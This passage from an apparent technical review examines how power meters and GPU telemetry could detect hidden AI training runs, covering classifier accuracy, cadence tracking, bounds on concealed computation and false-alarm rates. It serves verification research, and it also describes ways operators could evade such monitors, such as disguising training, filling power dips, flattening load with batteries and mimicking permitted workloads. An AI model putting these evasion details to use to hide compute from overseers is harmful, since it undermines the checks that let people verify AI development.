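These accuracies measure something different from the Supercloud scores. The network was reproducing groups that the team had derived from the same features, so a high score shows that the groups are consistent but not that the network can identify programs. Two unrelated programs with similar power curves belong in the same group. For instance, most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs fell in the broad category of compute-intensive work at high power. The accuracies also cover less than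 a third of the jobs that went into the clustering.

More useful for a verifier is what happened when the team trained on past months and tested on later ones. The average accuracy of a classifier trained on one month of jobs was 76% over the following week and 66% over the following three months. More history didn't reliably help:

| Months of training data | Known groups | Accuracy over the next week | Over the next month | Over the next three months |
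|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 52 | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 | 80 | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| 6 | 96 | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 | 96 | 87% | 92% | 49% |

The 49% comes from a single period, October to December, because the data ended there. Still, in every row, accuracy over three months was well below the 86% from the ordinary test. Karimi and colleagues planned to repeat the clustering every three to four months, with a person checking each new group before adding it.

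Their classifier was much better at recognising jobs that belonged to none of the known groups, with an accuracy of 82 to 91% that hardly fell over three months. This favours Kimpson's approach of checking for unfamiliar work, but so much legitimate work on a machine like Summit is unfamiliar that the check would raise false alarms constantly.

### How much a running job changes

Jobs starting and stopping caused less of one cluster's power variation than jobs already running did. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, added up the power of all 448 GPUs in TX-Gaia from March to September 2021, this time including users' jobs. The total averaged 31.2 kilowatts, and its largest change within five minutes was 28.3 kilowatts. Changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained 31% of the variance of the five-minute power changes,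 and the rest came from jobs that were already running.

Even a perfect list of start and stop times would therefore explain less than a third of this variation. Such slow changes don't hide a once-a-second cadence, but they disturb a classifier that relies on power levels or on patterns lasting minutes. TX-Gaia is small and runs many different jobs. In a datacenter dominated by one training run, that run's start, stop and pauses would probably explain much more of the variation.

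The cluster's use also changed in mid-May, when the average number of GPUs in use rose from about 250 to about 350. Yao and colleagues had trained a model to forecast power a day ahead, mostly on data from before the change. Its 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten, contained it only 63.4% of the time in August and September. Continually adjusting the intervals based on recent errors raised this to 87.3%.

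A fingerprinting system could adjust its thresholds in a similar way, but it could then miss hidden training if the recent readings it adapts to include that training. In Kimpson's experiments, a monitor missed hidden training when the recordings used to set its threshold included training.

#### Stalls

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, measured how often jobs hold a GPU without using it. They took readings every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs of six types at an academic AI cluster. They call a GPU "execution-idle" if a program is loaded but computing, memory and communication activity all stay near zero for at least five seconds. In jobs lasting two hours or more, GPUs were execution-idle for 19.7% of the time that a program was loaded, which accounted for 10.7% of the energy.

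A stalled GPU draws less power than a busy one but more than one with no program loaded. During one job on an L40S, power was about 110 watts in a stall and 35 watts after the program ended. A classifier trained only on the labels "busy" and "idle" may therefore have no suitable label for a stall. About half of the stalls followed a data transfer over PCIe, and another 17% followed access to network storage.

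Training jobs were execution-idle for 13% of their running time. If a classifier can recognise training only while the GPU is active, it can flag at most about 87% of these jobs' running time. Gargiulo and Kulp's looped workloads had no such limit. The idle time lowers the detection rate per window, but it hardly matters for classifying a whole job, because a detector would get many more chances to recognise training.

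Stalls are also a poor way to tell training from inference. Batch inference, which runs a model on a prepared set of inputs, was execution-idle for 12% of its running time, almost the same as training. Online services stood out more; they used 48% of their energy during stalls.

#### Code and input data

Users constantly change their code, for example by choosing another batch size or a faster routine for part of the model. These changes alter the length of a training step and the depth of its dips. Köhler and colleagues' results with different thread counts show a mild version of the problem, because their programs otherwise stayed the same.

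Researchers have studied the effect of input data less. Copos and Peisert gave each benchmark the same input every time, so their scores don't measure how well classification works on new inputs. They expect short windows to help, because a larger input may lengthen a phase of the program without changing what the phase looks like. They left tests of different inputs, program versions and compiler settings for later.

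Lei and colleagues measured this more directly for AI services. They replayed five request patterns based on real services, using the same 13-billion-parameter model, GPU type and serving software each time. The share of energy that was used during stalls ranged from 7% to 65%. User demand alone can therefore give one model very different power traces, so a verifier would need recordings of a declared service under both light and heavy load.

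#### Power limits

Operators often limit a GPU's power or clock speed. Suppose a GPU draws 300 watts while computing and 200 during the optimiser update (invented numbers). A 250-watt limit would reduce the difference between the two phases from 100 watts to 50. The computing phase would usually take longer too, so steps would repeat more slowly. The update already draws less than the limit, so it would change much less. A classifier trained without the limit could then be wrong about both the shape and the timing of a step.

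Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, a system for choosing such limits, classify GPU workloads by their power spikes. They take every reading of at least half the GPU's rated power, divide it by the rated power and sort the results into narrow bins. The workload's signature is the share of readings in each bin:

v_j = (readings in bin j) / (all readings of at least half the rated power)

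The researchers then group workloads with similar signatures, so that an operator can use programs already tested to predict how a new one will respond to a limit. Across 18 workloads, the average error was 4% for power and 3% for performance. The researchers chose these programs, which included scientific codes and language models, rather than profiling jobs submitted by a cluster's users.

Minos serves almost the opposite purpose to workload fingerprinting. It works best when many different programs fit into a few groups, whereas a verifier needs to tell some similar programs apart. Its power signature also discards the order of the readings. A GPU that alternates between 60 and 90% of its rated power every half-second has the same signature as one that does so every half-hour, although only the first resembles a typical training step. Minos's success is evidence that power varies systematically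 between workloads, but the method would need to include timing to be useful for detecting training.

#### Temperature and software updates

Hotter transistors leak more current, so the same job can draw slightly more power on a warm day. A chip that gets too hot also slows down, but the resulting drift in a large run's cadence can be small enough for a detector to allow for. Temperature is a bigger problem when a classifier uses it as an input, because it also depends on the cooling and on what the GPU was doing a few minutes earlier. Two of the seven Supercloud readings are temperatures.

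A software update can change a program's power trace without changing the work it does, by replacing the routines that do most of a model's arithmetic or changing how well communication overlaps with computing. Updates may explain part of the falling accuracy at Summit, but Karimi and colleagues didn't separate their effect from that of new users, new programs or new inputs. Recording the same training job on the same GPUs just before and after an update would measure the effect.

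### The labels that an outside meter lacks

Nearly all of these results depend on records already sorted by job. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024) explains that the scheduler on the Supercloud can start recording when a job begins and stop when it ends, and that the records cover every GPU assigned to the job. Lei and colleagues matched every second of GPU activity to a job and discarded readings they couldn't match reliably. Karimi and colleagues used the scheduler's logs to find a job's nodes before averaging those nodes' power.

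Matching power readings to jobs takes care even with full access to the logs. Yao and colleagues found that TX-Gaia's GPU records used US Eastern time while its scheduler used Coordinated Universal Time, so the two were five hours apart until mid-March and four hours apart afterwards. Without a correction, the power readings would have been hours out of step with the scheduler's job records.

A verifier with only a facility meter has to work out from total power when a job began, how many GPUs it used and which part of the power it drew. On TX-Gaia, a job using 200 watts on each of eight GPUs would account for about 5% of the average GPU power, and changes in other jobs' power use could easily be larger. Copos and Peisert did not use separate readings for each node, but they knew which program they had run, and their data for busy racks were artificial mixtures. A training run that fills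 most of a site should be much easier to find, but so far researchers have only simulated detecting one from a facility meter.

The classification studies also assume that nobody is hiding anything. Copos and Peisert leave deliberate evasion out of their analysis, and the other teams don't test it. Lei and colleagues sorted jobs into training, inference and services using keywords in the jobs' descriptions, and they let users opt out of the recording. Both choices are sensible in a study of energy use, but a verifier couldn't accept either, because an operator with something to hide could rename a job or leave it out of the records.

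## A simulated facility with one large training run

A training run that dominates a datacenter should be the easiest kind to find with a facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this case and detected at least 96% of five-minute windows containing an undisguised run, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their detector needs only two power readings a second. However, every power trace came from a computer model, and they didn't check the part that simulates inference against real servers.

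### Nine jobs behind one meter

The simulated site runs nine jobs. The main job accounts for 90% of peak AI power, four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. The main job is a training run in half of the traces and an inference service in the other half. The small jobs are present in both, so a detector can't simply flag every trace that has a periodic pattern.

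For the main training run, Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model, with its 30% dip in power during each step, and added a drifting cadence. In the original model, each step's length varies independently, so the average cadence stays put. In a real run, one slow GPU or congested link can slow every step for a while. The new version therefore multiplies the cadence at step i by a factor g_i that wanders around 1:

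g_i − 1 = 0.98 (g_{i−1} − 1) + ε_i

Here ε_i is a small random number. Each step keeps 98% of the previous step's deviation, so a slowdown fades over roughly 50 steps. The researchers varied the typical size of the drift from 0 to 1.5 Hz.

They had to build the inference model themselves. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu left inference out because they expected it to be intermittent and to run on separate, lower-power equipment. The new model starts from a constant draw of half the peak power and adds three kinds of variation:

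- random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, which represent text generation
- a slow change in the strength of those fluctuations, which represents uneven use of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model
- short pulses for prompt reading, which arrive at random about once every 12.5 seconds

Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the fluctuations large, with a standard deviation equal to 40% of peak power, so that inference would be hard to tell from training. The simulated service has more power than the training run at the frequencies they search, but that power is spread out, with no narrow peak.

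The simulation uses the power levels of a single GPU board, with a peak of 850 watts for the AI work, 250 watts of constant overhead and 4 watts of meter noise. Detection depends on the ratios between these figures, so the results also apply to a much larger site with the same ratios. In the standard set-up, the meter takes 20 readings a second and the wiring passes every power swing through unchanged.

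### Following a cadence that drifts

The detector first cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping 16-second frames, each starting eight seconds after the previous one. For each frame, it calculates the signal's strength at each frequency. This produces a spectrogram, a grid of signal strength by time and frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

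The next step turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. For frequency bin k in frame j, the contrast is

L_kj = ln(S_kj / median of S in frame j)

where S is the signal's power in that bin. A typical bin has a contrast of about 0, and one with ten times the typical power has a contrast of 2.3. Dividing by the median stops a general rise in the site's power from looking like a rhythm.

The software then looks for the path through the map that collects the most contrast, choosing one bin per frame. It subtracts a penalty of 1 for every bin that the path moves between one frame and the next. The detector's score is the total for the best path, averaged over the N frames:

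V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

Suppose a training rhythm with a contrast of 2.3 shifts up by one bin, leaving a contrast of 0.2 in its old bin (invented numbers). A path that follows the rhythm scores 2.3 − 1 = 1.3 in that frame, because moving one bin carries a penalty of 1. A path that stays scores only 0.2, so the best path follows the rhythm. Random peaks in inference noise tend to appear in bins far apart. A jump of ten bins carries a penalty of 10, which is more than such a peak adds to the score.

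There are 23³⁶ (about 10⁴⁹) possible paths, but the software doesn't have to try them all. At each frame, it keeps only the best path ending in each bin, then extends those 23 paths by one frame. This method is called the Viterbi algorithm, and researchers had already used it to follow drifting tones in sonar recordings and search for gravitational waves.

Even a trace of pure noise has a best path, so the detector needs a score threshold. The researchers set it so that about 1% of traces with inference as the main job would exceed it. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

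### Detection rates

The tracker detected every training window when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looks for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

For a job with one-second steps, a drift of 0.1 Hz is a 10% change in speed, within the range production studies report. The simulated drift fades over about 50 steps, but some real slowdowns last for hours. These long slowdowns barely change the cadence within one five-minute window, so the fixed-frequency test might do better on real runs than these figures suggest. The tracker should handle both short and long changes in speed.

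Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark that uses the average spectrum of each kind of simulated trace, which no real verifier would have. It detected every training run at every level of drift, so the few runs the tracker missed were still distinguishable in the meter's readings.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The researchers set each threshold so that at most two of 200 simulated inference traces exceeded it. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

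They used a larger sample of 5,000 inference windows to combine results over a whole day. Each new window gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of those 5,000 windows that scored at least as high. The software converts it into

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the values of e together as the windows come in. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If only permitted work is running, e averages 1, so the product rarely gets that large. A window that scores above all 5,000 has a p-value of 1/5,001 and an e of about 35. Two such windows give a product of about 1,250, so an obvious training run could set off the alarm within ten minutes.

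In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this test raised three false alarms. The calculation treats each window's false alarms as independent, which might not hold at a real site. If a pump or a batch job produced a weak rhythm all day, every window would score slightly too high and the product would keep growing.

When operators disguised their training, the most effective strategy kept 13% of runs undetected for a full day. In a test with a small language model, that strategy required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

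### The slowest meter that works

The tracker works with a slow meter. Detection stayed near 100% when the researchers reduced the rate from 20 readings a second to two, but fell to 33% at one reading a second. A five-minute window at two readings a second contains 600 numbers, compared with 50 million in one of Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second windows.

At two readings a second, aliasing makes a 1.3 Hz cadence appear at 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still find it, because it only needs a persistent cadence in the range it searches. A meter that filters out false frequencies would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the range up to 1.7 Hz.

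The meter also has to average over short periods. The tracker still detected 94% of runs with a half-second averaging window, but only 32% with a one-second window, even at 20 readings a second. The readings inside Meta's rack power supplies would meet both requirements, but its rack logs would meet neither.

The third requirement concerns the equipment between the GPUs and the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested equipment that weakens a band of frequencies around the training cadence. Removing half of the signal at the centre of that band lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100% of it around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced detection to between 45 and 63%. They also simulated filling the main run's power dips with extra computation, and the tracker still detected every run. However, the eight small jobs still had their own rhythms, which may have triggered the tracker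 when the dips were nearly full. They didn't simulate batteries or capacitors large enough to flatten the load completely, which could leave no rhythm for the tracker to detect.

The simulated meter also never rounds its readings. This probably doesn't matter at a site where one run uses 90% of the AI power, because the swing is so large. It could matter for a small run behind a meter with coarse steps.

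### How well the simulation matches a real site

Ko and Zhu describe the division of power between the jobs as an educated estimate, based on the growth of frontier training runs and on conversations with datacenter developers. It may suit a site built for one large run, but it suits a cloud datacenter much less well because customers there run many jobs of similar size.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested smaller shares for the main run, down to 20% of the peak AI power, and the tracker flagged every window. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they gave the freed power to the small training runs and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. At the lowest setting, those eight jobs had 80% of the power, and any of them could have triggered the detector.

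A verifier is more likely to worry about a training run that uses 20% of the power at a site where inference uses the other 80%. In this model, the run's power would swing by 6% of the site's peak AI power, while the inference would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 32%. The training swing is concentrated at one frequency, which makes it easier to detect, but the researchers didn't test whether that is enough. The closest test combined a training run with unrelated work that made up half of the load. Three classifiers, which used the tracker's score along with other features or the shape of the power trace, recognised the training run every time.

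#### Inference may be quieter than the model

The inference model behaves like a single copy of a service, so it leaves out the partial cancelling between independent copies. That cancelling should make a large training run easier to find but could also cause more false alarms.

The contrast map compares each frequency with the others in the same frame, so loud inference noise hides the weak rhythms of the permitted small jobs. If the noise shrinks, those rhythms stand out more. By a rough calculation from the model's parameters, a few hundred independent copies would be enough for a fine-tuning job with just over 1% of the site's AI power to rise above the inference noise. A verifier would then have to set the threshold higher or account for a rhythm's absolute size. Making inference loud is therefore a cautious choice for detecting training but not for estimating false alarms.

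Measured inference traces that could test the model already exist. In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) recorded power on A100 and H100 servers running seven language models. Power closely followed the number of requests a server was handling. It rose sharply when a new prompt arrived, stayed fairly level while the language model generated text, and dropped when a request finished.

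For ordinary models, the remaining variation was nearly independent from one quarter-second to the next. For mixture-of-experts models, it was more strongly correlated over time, which supports including a slow component in the simulation. The simulation keeps the average load constant, so it leaves out changes in load as the number of requests varies. Those changes are mostly irregular, and the tracker should be able to ignore them unless requests arrive on a schedule.

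Wilkins and colleagues also released software that uses their recordings to generate power traces for a whole site. The traces have four readings a second, which is enough for the tracker, so running it on them would be an easy first check of its false-alarm rate. The public recordings by Vercellino and colleagues could help with both halves of the simulation because they cover inference as well as fine-tuning. Neither dataset includes a frontier-scale run or readings from a real facility meter.

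#### Training outside the searched range

The tracker searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Some real jobs take tens of seconds per step. A verifier could search for these slower rhythms by using longer frames, but a 20-second step would need frames several times as long as the current 16 seconds. A five-minute window would then contain far fewer independent frames, so the verifier would probably need longer windows too.

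The simulation also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which minutes of text generation can separate the updates. It includes one example of loosely synchronised training, with an irregular and drifting cadence. One of the three classifiers detected all of the loosely synchronised runs, while the other two detected 59% and 47%.

### Other loads with a steady rhythm

The tracker can detect a rhythm but can't identify its cause. To find out whether a more elaborate classifier could, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers information such as the regularity of the rhythm and the shape of each cycle. All three separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then classified five periodic loads that don't train a model:

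| Simulated load | Share of traces labelled as training |
|---|---:|
| Repeating loop of non-AI code | 100% |
| Inference with requests in regular waves | 100% |
| Hardware power controller switching between two levels | 100% |
| Calculation of gradients that never updates a model | 97 to 100% |
| Complete training loop that discards its updates | 100% |

These figures show what would happen if such a load dominated the meter reading, but not how often that happens. The researchers made the rhythms strong, with the controller's power swinging by 30% of the peak and the waves of requests raising and lowering inference power by half. Real power controllers are probably a much smaller problem at a large site, since they are unlikely to switch at the same time.

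Offline batch inference and groups of servers that only read prompts are a more realistic worry. Recording a few such jobs across many servers would show whether their timing patterns resemble those of training.

Any method that uses only the power trace has to treat two jobs with the same trace alike, so a better classifier can't distinguish real training from a training loop that discards its updates. Faster sensors have the same limitation. In Kimpson's later H200 recordings, the detector at the GPU's supply cable also flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates. An alarm is therefore evidence of a training-like schedule, and someone still has to find out whether a model was learning.

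Gravitational-wave researchers have a similar problem with periodic noise from their own instruments. They keep a list of the known frequencies and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could make such a list for each site, though this would require access to the hardware. The tracker would also miss real training at the listed frequencies.

Permitted training is harder to put on a list. An agreement might allow fine-tuning, or training runs below a certain size, and the tracker would flag those too if they were prominent enough. The verifier would then need to know how much computation was taking place.

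### How much computation a meter can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues took up that question in their paper on covert compute. They used only the total energy over a period and ignored its timing. They summarise the result as a ratio, β:

β = (largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading can't rule out) / (computation the GPU could do at full speed in the declared number format)

A β of 0 would mean the reading rules out any hidden work, while a β of 1 would leave room for as many hidden operations as the GPU could do if it did nothing else for the whole period.

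The ratio is above zero because the verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work should use. On an A100, one 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values the GPU was multiplying. The GPU's overhead also varied over a range of 41 watts, after allowing for sensor error. A verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain. If the declared work used less than that total, the difference could have powered something else.

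The cheapest hidden operation in their measurements was an 8-bit one, at 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work uses a share h of the GPU's capacity, energy limits the hidden work to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 2.14h + 0.26

in units of that capacity. The 0.26 comes from the uncertain overhead. Hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time. An A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the time limit is 2(1 − h). The smaller of the two limits applies. The energy limit rises with h and the time limit falls, so the worst case is where they meet, at h = 0.42:

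β = 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

The result can exceed 1 because the hidden operations are 8-bit, while the capacity in the denominator is measured in slower 16-bit operations. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues consider highly likely for training a frontier model, the worst case would be 0.66.

The bound of 1.16 may be too pessimistic because it combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and one real job may not be able to achieve all three. In a test on an A100, hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the energy limit. The worst case for the A100 should therefore be between 0.41 and 1.16, so total energy is a weak check by itself.

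Extra information reduces the bound a lot. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---:|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on the verifier's own hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two transformer blocks that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
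| The GPU's overhead is that of a GPU in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The biggest practical obstacle is in the second row, where running the work again helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's GPU. The energy per operation depends on the voltage, which changes with the clock. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, β stays close to 1. They also assume that the two sets of hardware differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3%, which supports the assumption for identical GPUs. A difference of 0.2 picojoules between manufacturers, however, would raise the 0.34 to about 0.54.

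The third row depends on what the hidden work is. The 0.51 picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless to someone training a model. Operations in the two transformer blocks, running on real text, use at least 2.53 picojoules each. This is a more realistic figure for useful work, but the researchers don't claim that all useful work uses that much energy.

A US executive order once required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If both ratios held for a site with 100,000 A100s, the hidden capacity would be enough to reach that number in about 32 days at 1.16, or about 21 months at 0.059.

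Kimpson and colleagues don't give a site-wide version of the bound, so these times are only illustrative. They measured single A100s using the GPU's own energy counter. A facility meter would also include cooling and conversion losses, which would add to the uncertain overhead. Overhead already accounts for about 70% of the lowest bound, and measuring it directly on one GPU would cut β from 0.059 to about 0.030. Using the timing of the power draw as well as the total might reduce the uncertainty further, but they left that for later work.

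## False alarms when thousands of GPUs are watched

A verifier with a sensor on each of 100,000 GPUs would get 100,000 results per window, and if the operator is mostly honest, nearly all would concern permitted work. Even a low false-alarm rate would produce thousands of false flags in each window. Whether the verifier can get rid of them depends mainly on whether the errors occur at random or recur with the same workloads.

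### One correct flag in four

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier detected 98.9% of training windows and flagged 3.06% of the others. In their data, 62% of the runs were training. Suppose instead that only 1% of 100,000 GPUs are training and that both rates still hold. In each window, the classifier correctly flags

1,000 × 0.989 = 989

GPUs and wrongly flags

99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029

so only about 25% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share π of the GPUs is training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate,

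precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Share of GPUs training | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 62% | 61,318 | 1,163 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

Better detection would barely improve precision. At a 1% share, a perfect detection rate would add only 11 correct flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise precision to about 40%.

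Computer security has had the same problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 98% of them false. Studies of power stations and factories suggest that most operators no longer trust an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

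Axelsson also suspected that a large test of intrusion detectors had understated their false alarms, because the test introduced new attacks but kept the same kind of background traffic. The 3.06% figure has a similar weakness, because Rahman and Tajdari didn't record inference services with many simultaneous users.

### One alarm in 8.8 hours

Kimpson's monitor for undeclared work raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce

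100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400

false alarms an hour. A single event is a weak basis for this estimate. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected alarms. For the fleet, that means anywhere from about 290 to 63,000 an hour.

The estimate also assumes that the fleet is idle 95% of the time, like the GPU in the test. For text generation alone, Kimpson's upper bound of 6.3 alarms an hour would allow 630,000 an hour across the fleet. These bounds are approximate because the monitor's windows overlap, which means its alarms are not fully independent.

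Establishing an acceptable false-alarm rate would require much longer tests. If a monitor raises no false alarms in T hours, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/T per hour. Showing that 100,000 GPUs would produce at most one false alarm an hour would take 300,000 GPU-hours without one, which is 34 years on one GPU or three hours on the whole fleet. The fleet test is practical if the verifier can be sure that the GPUs are doing only permitted work, but 100,000 GPUs running the same program would provide far fewer than 100,000 independent tests.

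A reported rate of zero needs similar care because it may not hold on new recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for catching disguised training and set its threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another. On 100,000 GPUs, that would be 600 or 2,500 extra false flags per window, depending on the version.

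### Requiring several flagged windows

The simplest remedy is to ignore isolated flags. Suppose that the telemetry system raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows, and that errors in different windows were independent. The chance of a false alarm from five windows would be

10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵ ≈ 0.027%

for f = 3.06%. Across 99,000 GPUs without training, that is about 27 false alarms, while nearly all of the 1,000 training GPUs would still raise one. Precision would rise from 25% to 97%.

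The errors are probably not independent. When Rahman and Tajdari lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0%. Many of the remaining errors probably recur throughout a run, since eight times as much data should have removed most random ones.

A classifier with an average false-alarm rate of 3% might wrongly flag every permitted workload in a random 3% of its windows, in which case a vote over many windows would remove almost every error. But it might instead flag the same 3% of permitted workloads in every window and never flag the rest. Voting would not help then, because each new window would repeat the same error. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, about 3,000 would stay in alarm for as long as they ran those workloads.

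Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, when trained on disguised examples, is a clear case of the second kind. It flagged 16.7% of Kimpson's declared inference windows, including every prompt-reading window and no text-generation windows. In a datacenter with separate servers for reading prompts, it would flag those servers constantly.

Other errors are brief. Kimpson's own detector flagged five of 850 text-generation windows, and each was the first window of its run. Requiring several flags before raising an alarm would remove most errors like these. The error rate on idle windows was less predictable, at 0.1% one day and 9% the next. At those rates, a fleet of 100,000 idle GPUs could go from about 100 false flags per window to 9,000 overnight.

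The monitor's existing three-of-five rule is a weak test of whether an error persists, because its five overlapping windows together cover only nine seconds. Kimpson tried rules ranging from two flags out of three to five out of five. All detected every scored training episode, with up to two false alarms during text generation and up to four during idling. Spacing the windows over several minutes would test persistence better, and the added delay would be small compared with a training run that lasts weeks.

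### Pooling the GPUs of one job

Combining the results from all the GPUs in a job reduces the number of inspections even if it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Suppose the 1,000 training GPUs are running one job and the other 99,000 are running 990 jobs of 100 GPUs each. With one decision per job and the same error rates, the verifier would expect about 30 false flags and one correct one. Precision would fall from 25% to 3%, but the verifier would have 31 jobs to inspect instead of 4,018 GPUs. Error rates are therefore hard to compare unless they refer to the same unit, such as a window, a job or a day.

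Pooling can also improve accuracy if the GPUs make different errors. If the errors of any two GPUs in a job have a correlation of ρ, the average over n GPUs is about as reliable as the average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 GPUs are worth only about two. GPUs in the same job run nearly the same program at the same time, so the correlation may well be high. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings from eight-GPU servers could provide a first estimate.

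A verifier could also use the total number of flags across the fleet instead of relying on individual flags. If no GPU were training, the telemetry classifier would flag about 3,060 of 100,000. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of this number would be only 54, so the 4,018 flags in the example would be overwhelming evidence that something had changed. But a single popular new inference service could produce the same total by raising the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to 4.02%.

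Pooling by job also requires knowing which GPUs are running the same job. The operator's scheduler has this information, but a verifier may not trust it. The verifier could instead group GPUs whose power use rises and falls together, though this may not work for jobs whose GPUs lack a strong shared pattern of power use.

### Tests that run continuously

A false-alarm rate of 1% per window is too high for a meter that produces a result every five minutes. In a day of 288 windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

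1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 94%

if the windows are independent. Kimpson and colleagues' running product avoids this. With permitted work, the chance that it ever exceeds its threshold of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The three false alarms in their 2,000 simulated days correspond to a rate of 0.15%, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.44%. They also tried simply counting flagged windows. That rule raised two false alarms, but the verifier has to choose the length of the observation in advance.

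If each of 100,000 GPUs had its own running test with the same guarantee, the verifier would expect at most 100 false alarms in total, no matter how long the monitoring lasted. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 would lower that limit to one. An obvious training run would then need four windows instead of two to set off the alarm.

A running product is slow to detect training that starts late, because it typically shrinks by about 18% per window during permitted work. After 30 days of such work, it would be so small that even an obvious training run would take about 39 hours to raise it above 1,000. This problem didn't arise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations because training began in the first window.

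Methods for detecting a change partway through a recording largely solve it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up the evidence for every possible starting time. In a simple version, the score D after each window is

D_new = (D_old + 1) × e

where e is the evidence from that window. With Kimpson and colleagues' formula, e is never below 0.5, so neither is the score, and an obvious training run can raise it quickly after any number of quiet days. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a review of such tests, measures false alarms by the average time until the first one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also limits the chance of a false alarm within m windows to m/A, where A is the threshold. With A = 1,000,000, the expected number of false alarms across 100,000 sensors is at most

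100,000 × 288 / 1,000,000 ≈ 29

a day. An obvious run would still set off an alarm within about 20 minutes. This limit doesn't require the errors on different GPUs to be independent, although correlated errors could cause many of the false alarms on the same day.

These guarantees depend on an accurate model of permitted work, and a small recurring error can quickly break the running product's guarantee. If a harmless job always scores just inside the top 10% of the reference recordings, each window multiplies the evidence by 1.58, and the product exceeds 1,000 after 16 windows, or 80 minutes.

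### Following up an alarm

A verifier can find out whether a site is breaking the rules by inspecting a random sample of the flags. If 25% of the flags are correct, as in the first example, a sample of 17 has a 99% chance of including at least one GPU that is training. If only 3% are correct, the sample would have to be about 145. Sampling works only if the inspection can show what the GPU was doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors review the code when a chip's activity matches no approved signature.

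Recurring errors are easier to handle by inspection than by voting. Thousands of false flags may come from a few permitted workloads, so reviewing each workload once could explain them all. The verifier could then add recordings of those workloads to the reference, but it might also accept hidden work that resembles them. Kimpson, citing a 2010 paper by Sommer and Paxson on network intrusion detection, notes that abnormal behaviour is hard to recognise when normal behaviour is open-ended. An agreement can reduce this difficulty by requiring operators to declare every workload.

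A second automatic check could filter the flags before they reach inspectors. If it confirmed 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones (invented rates), 890 correct flags and 151 false ones would remain, a precision of 85%. The second check has to make different errors from the first. If both mistake prompt reading for training, the second will confirm the false flags that this mistake produces.

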